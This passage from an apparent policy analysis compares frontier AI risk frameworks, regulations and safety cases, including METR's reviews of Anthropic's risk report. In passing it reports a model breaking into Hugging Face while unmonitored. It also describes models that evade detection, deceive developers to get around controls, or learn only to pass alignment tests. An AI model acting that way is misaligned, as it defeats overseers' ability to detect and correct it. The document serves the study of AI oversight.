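The reliability engineer who wrote MIRI's 2025 review objects that the companies' frameworks do not estimate the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Without that figure, nobody can tell how reassuring a passed test is. Suppose a company believes there is a 30% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Its test catches 80% of models that have crossed and wrongly flags 10% of those that have not. If the model passes, the chance that it has crossed anyway is

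(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

A test that caught 95% would lower this to about 2%. The company might accept one of these risks and not the other.

OpenAI partly answers the objection in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The company treats the ability it measures in one round of testing as a minimum, because users may later get the model to do more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in three of its four risk domains, but it gives no figures in its description of the process.

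Such a margin helps only if the company already suspects the model. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring every model would not have depended on that estimate. OpenAI's August rule still required the new monitoring in reinforcement learning only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the company was monitoring all use of its frontier models in research and by its own staff, according to 日本時事新聞.

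Some thresholds are hard to test even in principle. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, and one sign that a model has reached the second is that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A test for that ability might therefore fail to detect it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

Outside reviewers may also interpret a company's evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare, so a company that is late to recognise it has crossed the threshold loses some of that time.

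Better tests would not show whether the frameworks list the right risk domains. The Oxford-hosted review of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues describes risk management as identifying, analysing and mitigating risks. Most of the detail in the frameworks concerns analysis and mitigation within domains already chosen. The review finds that frontier AI practice often departs from established risk management, and this emphasis may be one reason.

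### What the EU, California and the White House ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and the Code provides for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. None of the other rules discussed here comes as close to requiring a search for unlisted hazards. Once a company identifies a risk, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

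The legal requirements seem to have lengthened OpenAI's list of risks. Its governance framework covers the Code's four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, which were not separate categories in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The company has no developed tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

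In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. A developer could therefore comply without looking for other risks. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an equally dangerous model trained with fewer could be exempt.

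Both sets of rules require incident reports. The Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These deadlines start when the company learns of the problem. OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack on Hugging Face about a week after the attack ended, so even a one-day deadline would not have required a report before then.

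The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, deals more with how companies are organised. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

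| Rules | Main hazard-specific duties | Main general duties | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frameworks | Test for named capabilities and add safeguards at each threshold | Investigate and respond to safety incidents of any type | The published thresholds and test results, but not what the tests missed |
| Anthropic's policy | Assess misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons | Publish risk reports | The reasoning, except where Anthropic removes details |
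| Google DeepMind's framework | Test for capabilities on foreseeable paths to severe harm | Oversee the policy and update it | The published thresholds |
| EU Code | Assess four named risks and set measurable tiers | Look for other risks and report serious incidents | Regulators can check the process and the reports |
| SB 53 | Set thresholds for catastrophic risks | Report critical incidents | Anyone can check that a framework exists, and the state receives the reports |
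| White House Accord | None among the commitments with deadlines | Form a safety team, hire an auditor and meet control standards | Whether the company has hired an auditor, and later what the auditor finds |

### The turn to safety cases

A threshold system usually lets work continue unless a test shows that a model has become dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the work is safe before going ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

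*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's guidelines by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team makes the case that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in that case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all training that relied on the case.

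The guidelines combine the two approaches. The requirement that monitors reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour is hazard-specific, while the veto and the pause work whatever the reason for concern. The dissenting report could reveal hazards that the training team missed, as the second team did in the antibiotics study. It will probably reveal fewer than an independent analysis would, because its author starts from the training team's argument.

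In November, OpenAI included safety cases in its account of how it manages models from training to release. It now also reviews a model and its safeguards before moving the model from research to use by staff, and again before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

Specialists in safety assurance have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Habli and colleagues had already noticed that arguments that a model is aligned often leave out the setting in which people will use it. For instance, an argument that the hospital's model has no hidden aims would not cover a pharmacist who approves an outdated dose. OpenAI's proposal is less open to this criticism because a training run uses known computers behind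 known barriers. A safety case for releasing the same model to millions of users would be much harder to write.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic therefore tries to put a limit on an unknown danger as well as on known ones. The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so a reviewer can directly challenge whether the list of threats is complete.

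If a model did have undetected misalignment of this kind, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the protections work, the chance of a catastrophe from this source is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If the 2% should be 10%, the result is 4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic can rule out undetected misalignment.

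In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and give less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their case for low risk will therefore weaken as models become more capable, unless the evidence about alignment and safeguards improves too.

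The review also shows that an outside reviewer's conclusions depend on what the company shares. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view. For its November review of automated research, METR received extensive other non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

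Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready to support it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. They report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. This is a problem for the Accord's auditors too, because they can confirm that a company followed its procedure without learning whether the procedure detects misalignment.

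OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine more than its documents. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and a procedure for settling disputes. Assessors who can talk to staff are more likely to hear about problems that no list of thresholds would have included, such as the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May.
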